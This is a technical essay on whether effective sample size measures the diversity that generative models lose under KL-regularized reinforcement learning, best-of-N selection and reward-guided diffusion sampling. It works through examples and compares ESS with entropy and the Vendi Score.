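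When rewards are simply right or wrong, equal KL means equal ESS for any methods that improve the success rate and whose weights depend only on the reward. This is because the new success rate determines the weights on right and wrong answers. For example, best-of-16 with a perfect checker, choosing at random among tied answers, raises a 25% success rate to 99%. A tilt with β = 0.18 gives the same distribution.

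Measured by ESS, the loss of diversity is largest on the prompts where the reference model does worst. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, compared the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version tuned by reinforcement learning to match its prompts more accurately. The tuned model solved 20 of 398 prompts that the original failed in 128 attempts each. With 1,024 attempts, the original solved half of those 20. For a prompt that the original solves once in 500 attempts, a tuned model that always succeeds has an ESS fraction of at most 0.002. But nearly all of the variety lost on such a prompt consists of wrong images that few users would want.

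### Small reward gaps and inherited imbalances

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that a loss of diversity is often the correct solution to the objective. Mode collapse means that a model concentrates on one or a few kinds of output although other good ones exist. Their argument starts from the ratio of two outputs' probabilities under the tilt, in which Z cancels:

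π*(a)/π*(b) = (π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

The ratio between two outputs' probabilities therefore grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. Suppose two poems are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1. In the Bradley-Terry model, the better poem wins only 52.5% of comparisons. With β = 0.05, the tilt makes it 7.4 times as likely as the other, and with β = 0.01 about 22,000 times. GX-Chen and colleagues say that a low β, such as 0.001, effectively leaves a single solution.

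If two outputs have the same reward, the exponential is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 20% of the time and by geometry 0.2% of the time, and the checker accepts both. Algebra remains 100 times as likely however small β is. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a cause of collapse too, and propose a change to the rewards, called MARA, that would even out the probabilities of good answers.

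The ESS fraction falls for the poems because their weights become unequal. But the algebraic and geometric solutions have equal weights, so ESS shows no loss between them, because the imbalance existed before tuning.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every output possible under the reference model keeps a nonzero probability. The probability is nonzero at the optimum, but it can be too small to matter. For the four goldfish poems with scores 0 to 3 and β = 0.04, the lowest-scoring poem would appear about 3 times in 10³³ draws.

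### Would forward KL help?

A common suggestion is to penalize forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), instead of reverse KL. Since forward KL becomes infinite when the tuned distribution drops an output, one might expect it to keep a wide range of outputs. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this intuition is unreliable, because changing the penalty also changes the optimum. Setting the derivative of the new objective to zero, while keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1, gives

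w(y) = β / (Λ − r(y))

The constant Λ is set so that the average weight is 1, and it is slightly larger than the highest reward when β is small. Outputs with equal rewards still get equal weights, so the 100-to-1 ratio of algebra to geometry stays. The weight no longer falls exponentially with the reward gap, but the best output can still get nearly all the probability. For the goldfish poems with β = 0.04, the best poem gets 98% of the probability under forward KL and practically 100% under reverse KL. The ESS fractions are 0.26 and 0.25, respectively, but under forward KL the other three poems still appear in about 2% of draws.

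Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a related result for distributions over reasoning strategies. If the gap between the best and second-best reward is large enough relative to β, the optimal distribution puts nearly all its probability on one strategy. This holds for both a KL penalty and a penalty based on Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure derived from KL.

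Some experiments nevertheless favour forward KL. In *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), training with reverse KL led to a single style of solution, while forward KL led to several. One likely reason is that the forward KL penalty uses samples from the initial model, so training still includes answers that the tuned model has almost stopped producing. This could prevent the model from losing those answers by accident, even though the optimum is concentrated. However, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better for mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the answers more random than was useful.

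### Losses that training adds

A trained model can lose more variety than the optimum does. Right-or-wrong rewards allow a clean separation of the two losses. If the tuned model always answers correctly, the definition of ESS gives

ESS fraction = q × (ESS fraction among correct answers)

The factor q is the loss at the optimum as β approaches 0. At that optimum, the ESS fraction among correct answers is 1, so any lower value means that training has caused additional loss.

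*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that when developers set β to exactly 0, the training signal depends only on whether an answer is correct. The objective then no longer favours any particular mix of correct answers, so a model that always repeats one correct answer scores as well as one that gives all of them in their original proportions.

Which answers survive can then depend on chance, and a small penalty may not prevent this. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, simulated a model with 300 possible responses, including two equally likely groups of 20 correct ones. At each step they drew 8, 16 or 32 responses and updated the model. The two groups' probabilities diverged even though their rewards were identical, and the gap was generally larger with fewer draws.

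Li and colleagues then ran 900 simulations with a β of 0.01 or 0.05. In some, one group started out smaller. In 92.4% of the 900 simulations, a group became so rare within 1,000 steps that the average batch contained less than one of its responses. The group recovered within the next 200 updates in only 2.6% of those simulations, because training cannot reinforce responses that the model doesn't sample.

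In the simulations with equal groups, about 96% of the original model's responses were correct, so removing only the wrong ones would leave an ESS fraction of 0.96. Losing one of the two groups as well would halve it to 0.48.

Another cause is that a neural network may be unable to represent the optimum. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three symbols, which the checker accepts if the first and last symbols match. The reference model generates a correct sequence 35% of the time. The tuned model's choice of each symbol depends only on the previous one, so it cannot reproduce all nine correct sequences in their original proportions while avoiding wrong ones. With β = 0.1, training put 97% of the probability on a single sequence, 000. This gives an ESS fraction below 0.2, compared with 0.35 for the reference model restricted to correct answers.

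A small β encourages this. Dropping half of the correct answers, by probability, adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL. With β = 0.04, this lowers the objective by only 0.028, so training favours dropping them whenever doing so raises the success rate by more than 2.8 percentage points.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute the loss of diversity to how training approximates the target, not to the target itself. They note that reverse KL to the target penalizes wrong answers heavily but penalizes missing correct ones relatively little. For right-or-wrong rewards, they accept the same formula for the optimum as GX-Chen and colleagues, despite seeming to contradict them. GX-Chen and colleagues object to the imbalance that the optimum inherits from the reference model, while Kruszewski and colleagues want to preserve the reference model's proportions.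 With graded rewards and a small β, even perfect training would concentrate the distribution.

The penalty in the code may also differ from the one in the formula. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that GRPO, a widely used algorithm for RLVR, adds an estimate of KL to its training loss in a way that biases its updates, so it does not optimize the stated objective. With a simpler estimator in the same place, the penalty's average effect on the updates is zero, as if β were 0.

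Training can also stop before it reaches the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues tested this with a known reward, a classifier's score for positive sentiment. After two million sampled continuations, the model's reward was still well below the best possible at the same KL, though longer training closed most of the gap. They could not compare the two at larger KLs, because estimating the optimum by reweighting reference samples would have taken too many samples. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that reinforcement learning used more KL than best-of-N for the same amount of optimization. This could not happen at the exact optimum, because the tilt gains at least as much reward as best-of-N for the same KL.

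For these reasons, one cannot calculate a trained model's ESS from β alone, but one can check how far the model is from the optimum by sampling outputs for a single prompt and comparing their rewards with their weights. Under the exact tilt, ln w = r/β − ln Z, so a plot of ln w against reward is a straight line with slope 1/β. If outputs with the same reward have clearly different weights, the difference must have come from training rather than from the objective.

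## What does guided sampling remove while an output is being generated?

Guidance steers a fixed model while it is generating an output, whereas best-of-N chooses among finished outputs. Most of the research concerns image diffusion models, but Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026) also steer language generation in *Steered Not Stirred*. The usual target is the exponential tilt with strength λ = 1/β, so an exact sampler would remove as much variety as the optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning. Practical samplers only approximate the tilt, and some lose far more variety than it requires.

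### Pushing each image towards reward

Gradient guidance adds a push towards higher reward at each of the diffusion model's steps, of which there are often 50 or 100:

direction = (model's own direction) + λ · (gradient of the predicted image's reward)

The reward model can only score finished images, so the sampler instead scores a prediction, which is the average of all the final images that the current noisy one could become. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models*, explain that this is inaccurate because the correct push depends on the average of exp(λr) over the possible final images, not on the reward of their average. For example, if a half-formed bird could still turn out red or blue, the average is a purplish blur, and we may learn little about either bird from its reward. By their analysis, the error grows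 at least in proportion to λ.

In one test, a gradient method called Universal Guidance raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's average score on ImageReward, the reward model used for guidance, from about 0 to 0.33. But the image model's score on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the right objects, counts and colours, fell from 0.43 to 0.36. Strong guidance can push images outside the range the reference model normally produces. These images have very large importance weights, so the ESS fraction approaches zero even if the images look very different from one another.

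Many image generators also use classifier-free guidance, with or without a reward model. At each step the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference. This roughly targets an exponential tilt whose reward is the log-probability of the prompt given the image, with λ equal to the guidance scale minus 1. Kim and colleagues use a scale of 7.5. If the prompt is twice as probable given one image as given another, the tilt multiplies the ratio of the images' probabilities by 2^6.5, or about 90. A higher scale generally makes images match the prompt better and vary less. If the reference model already includes classifier-free guidance, as it does in these experiments, ESS doesn't count any variety that guidance removed.

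### One step of a particle method

Particle methods generate several images together and periodically replace the unpromising ones with copies of the promising ones. The general technique is called sequential Monte Carlo, and a widely used version for diffusion models is Feynman-Kac (FK) steering. It needs only reward values, so it also works when the reward has no gradient. Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, set out a typical step:

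1. Move every unfinished image, or particle, one generation step forward.
2. Multiply each particle's weight by the exponential of the rise in its scaled reward, λr. If gradient guidance also moved the particle, include a correction for that.
3. Compute the ESS of the weights.
4. If the ESS is below a threshold, resample: draw a new set of particles with probabilities proportional to their weights, then make all the weights equal. Otherwise keep the particles and their weights.

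A common rule is to resample when the ESS falls below half the number of particles. *SteeringTTA* (Yu, Oh and colleagues, 2025) follows FK steering in using it. The method runs four particles, checks every five steps and resamples if the ESS is below 2.

Suppose a sampler with λ = 1 is drawing four pictures of a goldfish, and their predicted rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The weights are the same as for the four poems earlier, so the ESS is 2.09 and the sampler doesn't resample. A few steps later, the predicted rewards are 0, 2, 4 and 6. The ESS is 1.31, and the best picture has 86% of the weight. If the sampler resamples with four independent draws, there is a 56% chance that all four are copies of that picture. On average, about 1.5 of the four original pictures remain.

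### How resampling hides the loss

After resampling, the four weights are equal and the ESS is 4, its maximum, even if all four pictures are identical.

*Interacting Particle Guidance for Sampling Reward-Tilted Generative Priors* (Kalaivanan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows this on a problem with a known answer. The experiment used 256 particles to sample from a 256-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, and measured the error in the samples' average.

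| When the sampler resamples | Reported ESS fraction | Error in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.006 | 7.6 |
| When ESS falls below half | 0.77 | 4.5 |
| At every step | 1.00 | 3.7 |

Resampling made the samples more accurate. But even with a perfect ESS fraction, the error was more than four times the 0.84 of the paper's own method.

It is more useful to record the ESS just before each resampling, along with the number of original particles that still have descendants, which can never rise. One can also apply the ESS formula to the number of descendants of each original particle. If three of four final images descend from one particle and the fourth from another, the result is 4²/(3² + 1²) = 1.6. Resampling doesn't reset this figure to its maximum.

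Ancestor counts can overstate the loss, because copies made early can still become different images if the sampler adds fresh noise at each step. Copies made near the end have little time to diverge. Ancestors can also disappear by chance. With 16 equally weighted particles and independent draws, it takes about 30 resamplings on average for all 16 to share one ancestor. Using a threshold to decide when to resample reduces this chance loss, because the sampler skips resampling when the weights are nearly equal.

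Shared ancestry can also make individual outputs less accurate. In *Stein Guidance without Gradients*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) construct an example in which the sampler resamples at every step and the error in the distribution of a single output is proportional to the number of steps divided by the number of particles. Doubling the steps therefore requires twice as many particles for the same accuracy.

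Even before resampling, a high ESS doesn't necessarily mean that much of the reference model's variety remains. Subedi and colleagues note that, without resampling, the ESS fraction approaches 1/(1 + chi-squared), where chi-squared compares the ideal generation paths with those the sampler proposes. If the unguided reference model proposes the paths, this is the same ESS fraction as in the earlier sections. But if gradient guidance steers the particles almost perfectly, their weights are nearly equal and the fraction is close to 1 however far the target is from the reference model, so the particles' ESS measures how good the steering is.

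The weights π/π_ref avoid this problem, but they can't detect duplicates within a batch. Suppose a sampler draws one image from the reference model and returns four copies. Each copy, taken alone, follows the reference distribution exactly, so every weight is 1 and the ESS fraction is 1, even though the user gets only one distinct image. Evaluating particle methods therefore also requires measuring how much the images in a batch differ.

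### How similar the surviving images are

*Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (Zhai, Kasa and colleagues, 2026) proves that if one candidate has the highest reward at a resampling step, the probability that every resampled candidate is a copy of it approaches 1 as the tilting strength λ grows. For finite λ and K candidates, the probability that any other candidate survives is at most K times the other candidates' total share of the weight. If the best of four candidates has 99% of the weight, that probability is at most 4%.

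The proposition covers a single resampling step, so it doesn't by itself show that the finished images will look alike, but in the experiments they often did. Zhai and colleagues generated four images per prompt and measured their average pairwise difference with DreamSim, a metric trained to match human judgements of visual similarity. The image generator FLUX.1-dev scored 0.66 without steering and 0.31 with FK steering. Two other reward-steering methods, DAS and VASR, scored below 0.06.

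Resampling less often helps only a little. Kim and colleagues first ran FK steering with resampling every 20 steps, then tried adaptive resampling, which usually means resampling only when the ESS falls below a threshold. Diversity, measured from similarities between image embeddings, rose from 0.090 to 0.156. They say the results were still much more collapsed than those of their own method, LiDAR.

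LiDAR first generates a set of rough "lookahead" images, typically 50, in a few steps each and scores them with the reward model. It then pulls each new image towards the high-scoring lookahead images and away from the low-scoring ones, without making copies. Using more lookahead images raised the reward but reduced diversity.

LiDAR's results also show why one can't infer the loss of diversity from λ alone. Kim and colleagues set λ to 5,000. Under the exact tilt, a reward gap of only 0.01 would multiply the ratio of two images' probabilities by exp(50), so almost only the highest-reward images would remain. LiDAR's images remained visibly varied, so its distribution must be far from the exact tilt.

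### A minimum reward for every image

Zhai and colleagues propose a different target. Every image in the batch must reach a minimum reward, called the floor, and the batch as a whole must reach a minimum diversity. Exceeding the floor brings no further benefit. They argue that adding a diversity bonus to the reward would be worse, because greater diversity could then make up for a bad image.

SatisDive approximates this target with gradients. During generation, it sets a cutoff slightly below the best predicted reward in the batch. It mainly raises the reward of images below the cutoff and pushes apart those above it. In the second half, it also replaces images that seem unlikely to reach the cutoff with copies of better ones, but the diversity term and fresh noise then separate the copies.

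| Method | FLUX: worst image's reward | FLUX: DreamSim | SANA: worst image's reward | SANA: DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 8.60 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| FK steering | 9.54 | 0.31 | 1.06 | 0.25 |
| DAS | 10.06 | 0.06 | 1.10 | 0.02 |
| SatisDive | 9.39 | 0.56 | 1.29 | 0.59 |

These are averages over prompts from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of real users' requests. The reward model was HPSv3 for FLUX and ImageReward for the generator SANA-1.6B, so the two reward columns use different scales. Zhai and colleagues also varied the strength of SatisDive and FK steering to compare them at equal diversity, as measured by DreamSim. SatisDive's worst image then scored up to 0.43 higher than FK steering's on FLUX and up to 0.70 higher on SANA. For comparison, the unsteered model's worst image scored 1.05 below its average image on FLUX and 0.50 below on SANA.

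Some of the gain on SANA may be specific to ImageReward. On HPSv3, which wasn't used to steer SANA, SatisDive's images averaged 7.74, above the unsteered model's 7.53 but below FK steering's 7.98. SatisDive also requires a differentiable reward model, which FK steering does not need.

Another test suggests that much of the collapse comes from the samplers rather than their target. Zhai and colleagues capped the reward in DAS at the floor, so all images above it counted as equally good. The exact tilt would then keep those images in their original proportions, and about half of SANA's unsteered images were above the floor. But DAS's DreamSim score rose only from 0.016 to 0.066.

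Zhai and colleagues also prove what the best possible trade-off is between diversity and a guaranteed minimum reward, or floor. For each floor, no distribution that always meets it is more diverse than the reference model restricted to images above the floor. Raising the floor gives every best trade-off in turn. An exponential tilt generally isn't one of them, because at any finite λ it produces some images below the floor.

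The theorem assumes that removing possible outputs never increases diversity, and that removing outputs the reference model actually produces always reduces it. This is a strong assumption because it implies that two distributions with the same possible outputs are equally diverse, so an exponential tilt would lose no diversity at any finite strength.

Average pairwise difference, which the experiments use, doesn't satisfy the assumption. Suppose a model draws an orange goldfish 90% of the time, a black one 5% and a white one 5%, and any two colours differ by 1. Two random images differ by 0.185 on average. If a filter removes the orange fish, the average rises to 0.5, even though only two colours are left.

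ESS doesn't satisfy the assumption either, since a tilt lowers it without removing any output. But a short calculation gives the same frontier for ESS. Let a be the share of the reference model's images above the floor. Zhai and colleagues show that any distribution confined to those images has a KL divergence of at least −ln a. The ESS fraction is at most exp(−KL), so it can't exceed a. Filtering the reference model to keep only those images gives an ESS fraction of exactly a. By this measure, a filter is therefore better than a tilt for a developer who cares about the worst image.

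### Moving particles instead of copying them

Kalaivanan and colleagues' method, interacting particle guidance (IPG), avoids resampling. In an ordinary particle method, a particle gains weight when its reward rises faster than average. IPG instead gives the particles an extra velocity that compensates for the change in weight. If a region should gain probability, other particles move towards it, so IPG doesn't need to copy the ones already there.

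Finding the exact velocity is intractable, so IPG approximates it with a smooth function of the particles' positions, which requires solving N linear equations for N particles at each step. The approximation leaves a small change in the weights, which IPG ignores. In an image test with 16 particles, IPG took 122.9 seconds per image, compared with 122.1 for a standard particle method.

In that test, the samplers filled in the missing half of cat photographs. The average visual distance between the 16 completions was 0.004 with the standard method and 0.23 with IPG. The standard method's completions averaged slightly higher on PSNR, which measures closeness to the original photograph, at 16.0 against 15.7. But its best completion also scored only 16.0, while IPG's best scored 18.0.

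A test on proteins separates the sampler's losses from the target's more clearly. The samplers had to find a protein's shape from measured distances between its parts. Rotating the protein doesn't change these distances, so every orientation has the same reward, and an exact sampler would return random orientations that differ by 126.5 degrees on average. Structures from the two versions of IPG differed by 122 and 127 degrees. The standard method's 16 structures differed by only 0.6 degrees, and the sampler alone caused this loss, because the target would have preserved all of the variety in orientation.

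Variety was useful here too. The standard method found at least one designable structure (one that a real protein could plausibly fold into) for 7 of 15 proteins, while the two versions of IPG found one for 13 and 15.

These tests used rewards that measured agreement with data, not human preferences, so they don't show how much variety IPG would keep with a preference model. Kalaivanan and colleagues warn that particles may fail to cross between widely separated groups of outputs when the reward guides them much more weakly than the model does. They suggest that stronger regularization could help, but this would bring back the weights and the need for resampling. Because IPG treats all its particles as equally weighted, their ESS is always at its maximum and can't reveal whether they have failed to cross.

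## Does effective sample size really measure diversity?

Effective sample size (ESS) does not measure diversity in general. The ESS fraction measures how far the tuned distribution has moved from the reference model, and a distribution can move far while keeping its variety or even gaining some. The counterexamples below are short calculations from the definition of ESS, not published results.

### Movement without narrowing

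Suppose a model recommends a dog 90% of the time and a cat 10% of the time when someone asks which pet to get, and tuning makes the two answers equally likely. The weights w are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for the dog and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the cat. The average of w² under the reference model is 0.9 × 0.56² + 0.1 × 5² = 2.78, so the ESS fraction is 1/2.78 = 0.36. The model's answers have become more varied, but if the ESS fraction measured how much variety survived tuning, it would imply that the model had lost nearly two thirds of it.

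Tuning in the opposite direction, from 50/50 to 90/10, does reduce variety, but the ESS fraction is higher, at 0.61. Removing the cat from the 90/10 model would give 0.90. This happens because the average of w² equals the sum of π²/π_ref. Dividing by π_ref means that adding probability to a rare answer lowers the ESS fraction more than adding the same amount to a common one.

A single rare output can dominate the ESS fraction, as in the example of the poem that rose from once in a million draws to once in twenty. This can happen even when variety increases. Suppose a model gives each of 100 answers about 1% of the time, and a 101st answer once in 100 million draws. Tuning raises the rare answer to 1% and lowers each of the others to 0.99%, so the model now has 101 common answers instead of 100. The rare answer's weight is 1 million, which makes the average of w² about 10,000 and the ESS fraction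 about 0.0001. Yet KL is only 0.13 nats, and the original 100 answers still make up 99% of the output, in their old proportions.

We can compare these cases using the inverse Simpson index (an older name for the Hill number of order 2), which is 1 divided by the probability that two random draws give the same answer. The table also includes the last section's filter, which removes the 90% of goldfish pictures that are orange.

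| Change | ESS fraction | exp(−KL) | Inverse Simpson index, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 becomes 50/50 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 1.22, then 2.00 |
| 50/50 becomes 90/10 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 2.00, then 1.22 |
| A filter removes the orange fish | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.23, then 2.00 |
| One rare answer joins 100 common ones | 0.0001 | 0.88 | 100, then 101 |

Using exp(−KL) instead of ESS nearly fixes the last case but none of the others, because KL measures movement too.

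Language models can easily do something similar to the rare-answer example. Suppose a tuned model opens every reply with "Great question!", which the reference model does once in 10,000 replies, and then continues exactly as the reference model would after those words. This amounts to filtering the reference model's replies for that opening, so the ESS fraction is 1 in 10,000, even if the advice that follows is as varied as before.

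### When the rankings reverse

ESS can also rank two methods' diversity in the wrong order. With normally distributed rewards and equal KL, best-of-16 had almost five times the ESS fraction of the exponential tilt. If the reward measures how optimistic a goldfish poem is, the poems still vary in optimism as much as before under the tilt, which only shifts the bell curve. Under best-of-16, the standard deviation of the rewards falls to 0.54σ, because the best of 16 normal draws varies much less than a single draw. The filter that passes the top 16% had the highest ESS fraction of the three methods but leaves the smallest spread, 0.45σ.

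This doesn't prove that best-of-16 is worse for diversity, because the spread of rewards is only one kind of variety. It doesn't measure how many different poems there are at each level of optimism. If the reference model chose uniformly from a large, finite collection of poems, very optimistic ones would be scarce, and the tilt would often repeat them. Best-of-16 would then have the higher inverse Simpson index. Which ranking is right depends on whether the developer cares about the number of poems or the differences between them.

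The problem gets worse when tuning changes many features slightly. Shifting the mean of one normally distributed feature of the answers by one standard deviation gives an ESS fraction of exp(−1), or about 0.37. Doing the same to ten independent features, such as length and formality, gives exp(−10), or about 0.00005, even though every feature still varies as much as it did before.

### When the reading is right

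As with the four goldfish poems, ESS does measure diversity if the reference model is uniform. With M equally likely outputs, each weight is M·π(y), so the average of w² is M times the sum of π². Therefore

M × ESS fraction = 1 / (sum of π²) = inverse Simpson index

The value of 2.09 for the exp(r) tilt means that two poems from the tuned model are identical 48% of the time.

Real language models are far from uniform over their possible outputs, but a weaker reading of ESS always holds. If we treat each of 100 drafts from the reference model as a separate item, even when some are identical, ESS is the effective number of drafts after reweighting. Martino and Elvira (2026) give an intuitive interpretation in *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures*. If we draw pairs of drafts in proportion to their weights, ESS is the average number of pairs we draw until one contains the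 same draft twice. For the pet question, 100 drafts would typically include 90 dogs and 10 cats. Their ESS after tuning is 36, which is reasonable as a count of drafts, even though they give only two different answers.

Martino and Elvira also show that the usual formula belongs to a family of diversity indices, all applied to the normalized weights v (each weight divided by their sum):

ESS of order q = (sum of v^q)^(1/(1−q))

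These are the Hill numbers of the weights, and order 2 is the standard ESS. As the order approaches infinity, the formula gives 1 divided by the largest normalized weight, which is 1.55 for the four poems. In Martino and Elvira's simulations, orders above 2, which give the largest weights even more influence, best predicted the accuracy of importance sampling.

For measuring diversity, *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2023) instead recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5, because low orders are more sensitive to rare items. A change that improves ESS for its original purpose can therefore make it a worse measure of diversity.

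### Entropy and the Vendi Score

The simplest alternative is to measure each model's diversity separately, for example with the exponential of the entropy, and compare the results. For the pet question, this measure rises from 1.38 to 2, which agrees with common sense. But entropy, like ESS, counts every wording as a separate output. Long answers almost never repeat word for word, so their entropy may reflect choices of phrasing more than choices of content.

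The Vendi Score takes similarity into account. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, calculate it as follows:

1. Draw n outputs from the model.
2. Score the similarity of every pair, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. For texts, this usually means comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning.
3. Put the scores in an n × n matrix, divide it by n and find its eigenvalues, which add up to 1.
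4. Take the exponential of the eigenvalues' entropy.

The Vendi Score of n outputs is n if they are all completely different and 1 if they are all the same. Suppose two of four goldfish poems are close paraphrases, with a similarity of 0.9, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. The eigenvalues are 0.475, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.025, and the Vendi Score is 3.1. If the two poems were identical, the score would be 2.8, which is less than the number of distinct poems, 3, because the duplicated poem would make up half of the collection.

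Conclusions about what a model has lost can reverse depending on whether paraphrases count as different outputs. Suppose the reference model writes about two ideas, a pond and a bowl, and has ten equally likely wordings for each. One way of tuning it keeps a single wording of each idea, and another keeps all ten wordings about the pond and none about the bowl.

| What the tuned model keeps | ESS fraction | Vendi Score, before and after |
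|---|---|---|
| One wording of each idea | 0.10 | 2, then 2 |
| All ten wordings of one idea | 0.50 | 2, then 1 |

If different wordings of the same idea have a similarity of 1, the model that no longer mentions the bowl scores five times better on ESS.

Vendi scores also come in different orders, which Pasarkar and Dieng define by replacing the probabilities in a Hill number with the eigenvalues. At order 2 there is a direct link to ESS. The squares of a symmetric matrix's eigenvalues add up to the sum of its squared entries, so the order-2 score is 1 divided by the average squared similarity of two random draws. Friedman and Dieng also allow the items to have unequal probabilities. Using the normalized weights of the reference drafts as those probabilities gives

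order-2 Vendi score = 1 / (sum over all pairs i, j of v_i · v_j · similarity²)

This Vendi score equals ESS if each draft is similar only to itself. If the 90 dogs count as identical, and so do the 10 cats, the score is 2 instead of 36.

The Vendi Score also misses some changes, because it doesn't compare outputs with a reference. If tuning replaced 100 distinct answers with 100 new, equally distinct ones, the score would stay at 100, while the ESS fraction would be close to zero. Friedman and Dieng describe not needing a reference as an advantage, since it lets people score any collection of outputs, but it is a limitation for a developer who wants to know which of the original model's answers survive.

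The score also depends on what counts as similar. The 73 AI-built websites in *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) could count as 6 designs or as 16, depending on the measure. The order-2 Vendi score was 12.0 for images of the full pages and 16.3 for images of only the top part. Sorting the sites into six types, and counting each site that fitted none of them as its own type, gave an inverse Simpson index of 6.0 and an entropy-based number of 8.0.

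Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested how well 21 such measures work. They divide diversity into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the items fall into them) and disparity (how different the categories are). For each component they built sequences of five datasets in which only that component increased, and checked whether each measure put the datasets in the right order. Six measures did so reliably for all three components on simulated data, including the Vendi Score, but none did on sentences from Wikipedia. There, the average rank correlation with the correct order was 0.88 for the best measure, Graph Entropy, and 0.77 for the Vendi Score. The popular average pairwise distance did much worse, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. (The DreamSim comparisons in the last section also average pairwise distances,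 though for images, which this benchmark didn't cover.)

The choice of embedding also matters. When Su and colleagues used one that captures writing style, the measures could no longer detect differences in topic. ESS has the advantage of needing no embedding, but without one it can't measure disparity.

### How many samples an estimate needs

The examples so far use exact probabilities. In practice, a developer draws answers from one model and computes the probability of each under both models. The ESS estimated from n reference draws is at least 1, so the estimated fraction is at least 1/n.

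An ESS fraction estimated from n draws can't be lower than 1/n, and this floor is far too high for strong tuning. With normally distributed rewards and a KL of 10 nats, the tilt's true ESS fraction is exp(−20), or about 2 in a billion. With 10,000 draws, the lowest possible estimate is nearly 50,000 times that. An estimate could only be as low as the true value with about 500 million draws. KL estimates from reweighted reference draws have the same problem. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) shows that n draws can't give a KL above ln n, which is 9.2 nats for 10,000 draws.

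The exp(KL) rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis gives a sample size of about 22,000 draws at a KL divergence of 10 nats. That many draws may be enough to estimate an average under the tuned distribution, but not to estimate its ESS, which depends on much rarer outputs.

In one example, Chatterjee and Diaconis use 100 coin flips, with a fair coin as the proposal and a coin that lands heads 70% of the time as the target. KL is 8.2 nats, so their formulas give a required sample size of roughly 3,700, while a calculation based on the variance gives 2.8 million. The variance estimated from the samples themselves stayed fairly small from the start, which wrongly suggested that the estimate was already accurate. They prove that this flaw is general, because the estimated variance eventually falls below any chosen tolerance at a sample size that doesn't depend on the two distributions, even if the estimate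 needs far more samples to become accurate. The sample size in their theorem is astronomically large, and they have no proof for diagnostics based on normalized weights, such as ESS. But ESS can mislead for the same reason, since the sample may not contain the outputs that matter most.

Another of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples, restated here in terms of poems, shows how wrong the estimate can be. Suppose the reference model writes a million poems with equal probability, and the tuned model writes one of them half the time. The other poems each have a weight of about 0.5. In 10,000 reference draws, there is a 99% chance that the favoured poem never appears. All the sampled weights are then equal, so the estimated ESS fraction is 1, the maximum, while the true fraction is 4 in a million. Chatterjee and Diaconis used this example to show that the diagnostic they proposed, the largest weight's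 share of the total, can fail too.

Two checks would catch this case. The first is to average the weights, which should give 1. Here the average is 0.5 because half of the tuned model's probability is missing from the sample. This check requires the actual probabilities, since normalizing the weights would hide the gap. The second is to estimate the average of w² by averaging w over draws from the tuned model, since the favoured poem would make up half of those draws.

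Drawing from the tuned model helps less with the tilt. At a KL of 10 nats, half of the average of w comes from outputs that the tuned model produces about once in 260,000 draws. KL is much easier to estimate from these draws because it is the average of ln w rather than w. With 1,000 draws, the standard error of the KL estimate would be about 0.14 nats.

### Objections to the standard formula

Elvira and colleagues object to the formula even for its original purpose, because it rests on approximations. The derivation leaves out bias, which can be large in small samples. It also assumes at one step that the target's probabilities add up to 1, but drops this assumption later. In their tests, the formula's estimate was too high when the proposal had the wrong mean and sometimes too low when it had the wrong width. In one test with three proposals, the estimate was about a seventh of the true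 value.

These errors matter less for measuring diversity, because 1 divided by the average of w² describes exactly how uneven the weights are, whatever the variance of any estimate. Other objections still apply. For example, the true ESS is 0 when an estimate has infinite variance, but the formula never gives less than 1, so it makes the most extreme cases look better than they are.

ESS also doesn't depend on what one wants to estimate. In an example from Elvira and colleagues, the proposal and the target are the same normal distribution, so all the weights are 1 and ESS is at its maximum, but a sample of ordinary size is useless for estimating how often extreme values occur. Similarly, an ESS fraction of 1 means that tuning changed nothing, but a user who asks for ten poems may still see none of the rare ones.

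Their most direct objection is that the formula "clearly lacks the ability to assess the diversity" of the samples. Martino and Elvira add that equal weights can occur in "catastrophic scenarios", such as when all the samples lie close together. Elvira and colleagues would like a version that increases when the samples are farther apart. The similarity-weighted formula above does this, but it would still miss any output outside the sample.

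### Evidence from reinforcement learning on long texts

Some developers already calculate ESS while training language models. To save time, they have one copy of the model generate answers while another copy learns from them, so the answers come from a version that is several updates old. They correct for this by weighting each answer, or each token, by its new probability divided by its old one. This ratio is the same importance weight as before, with the older copy as the reference model.

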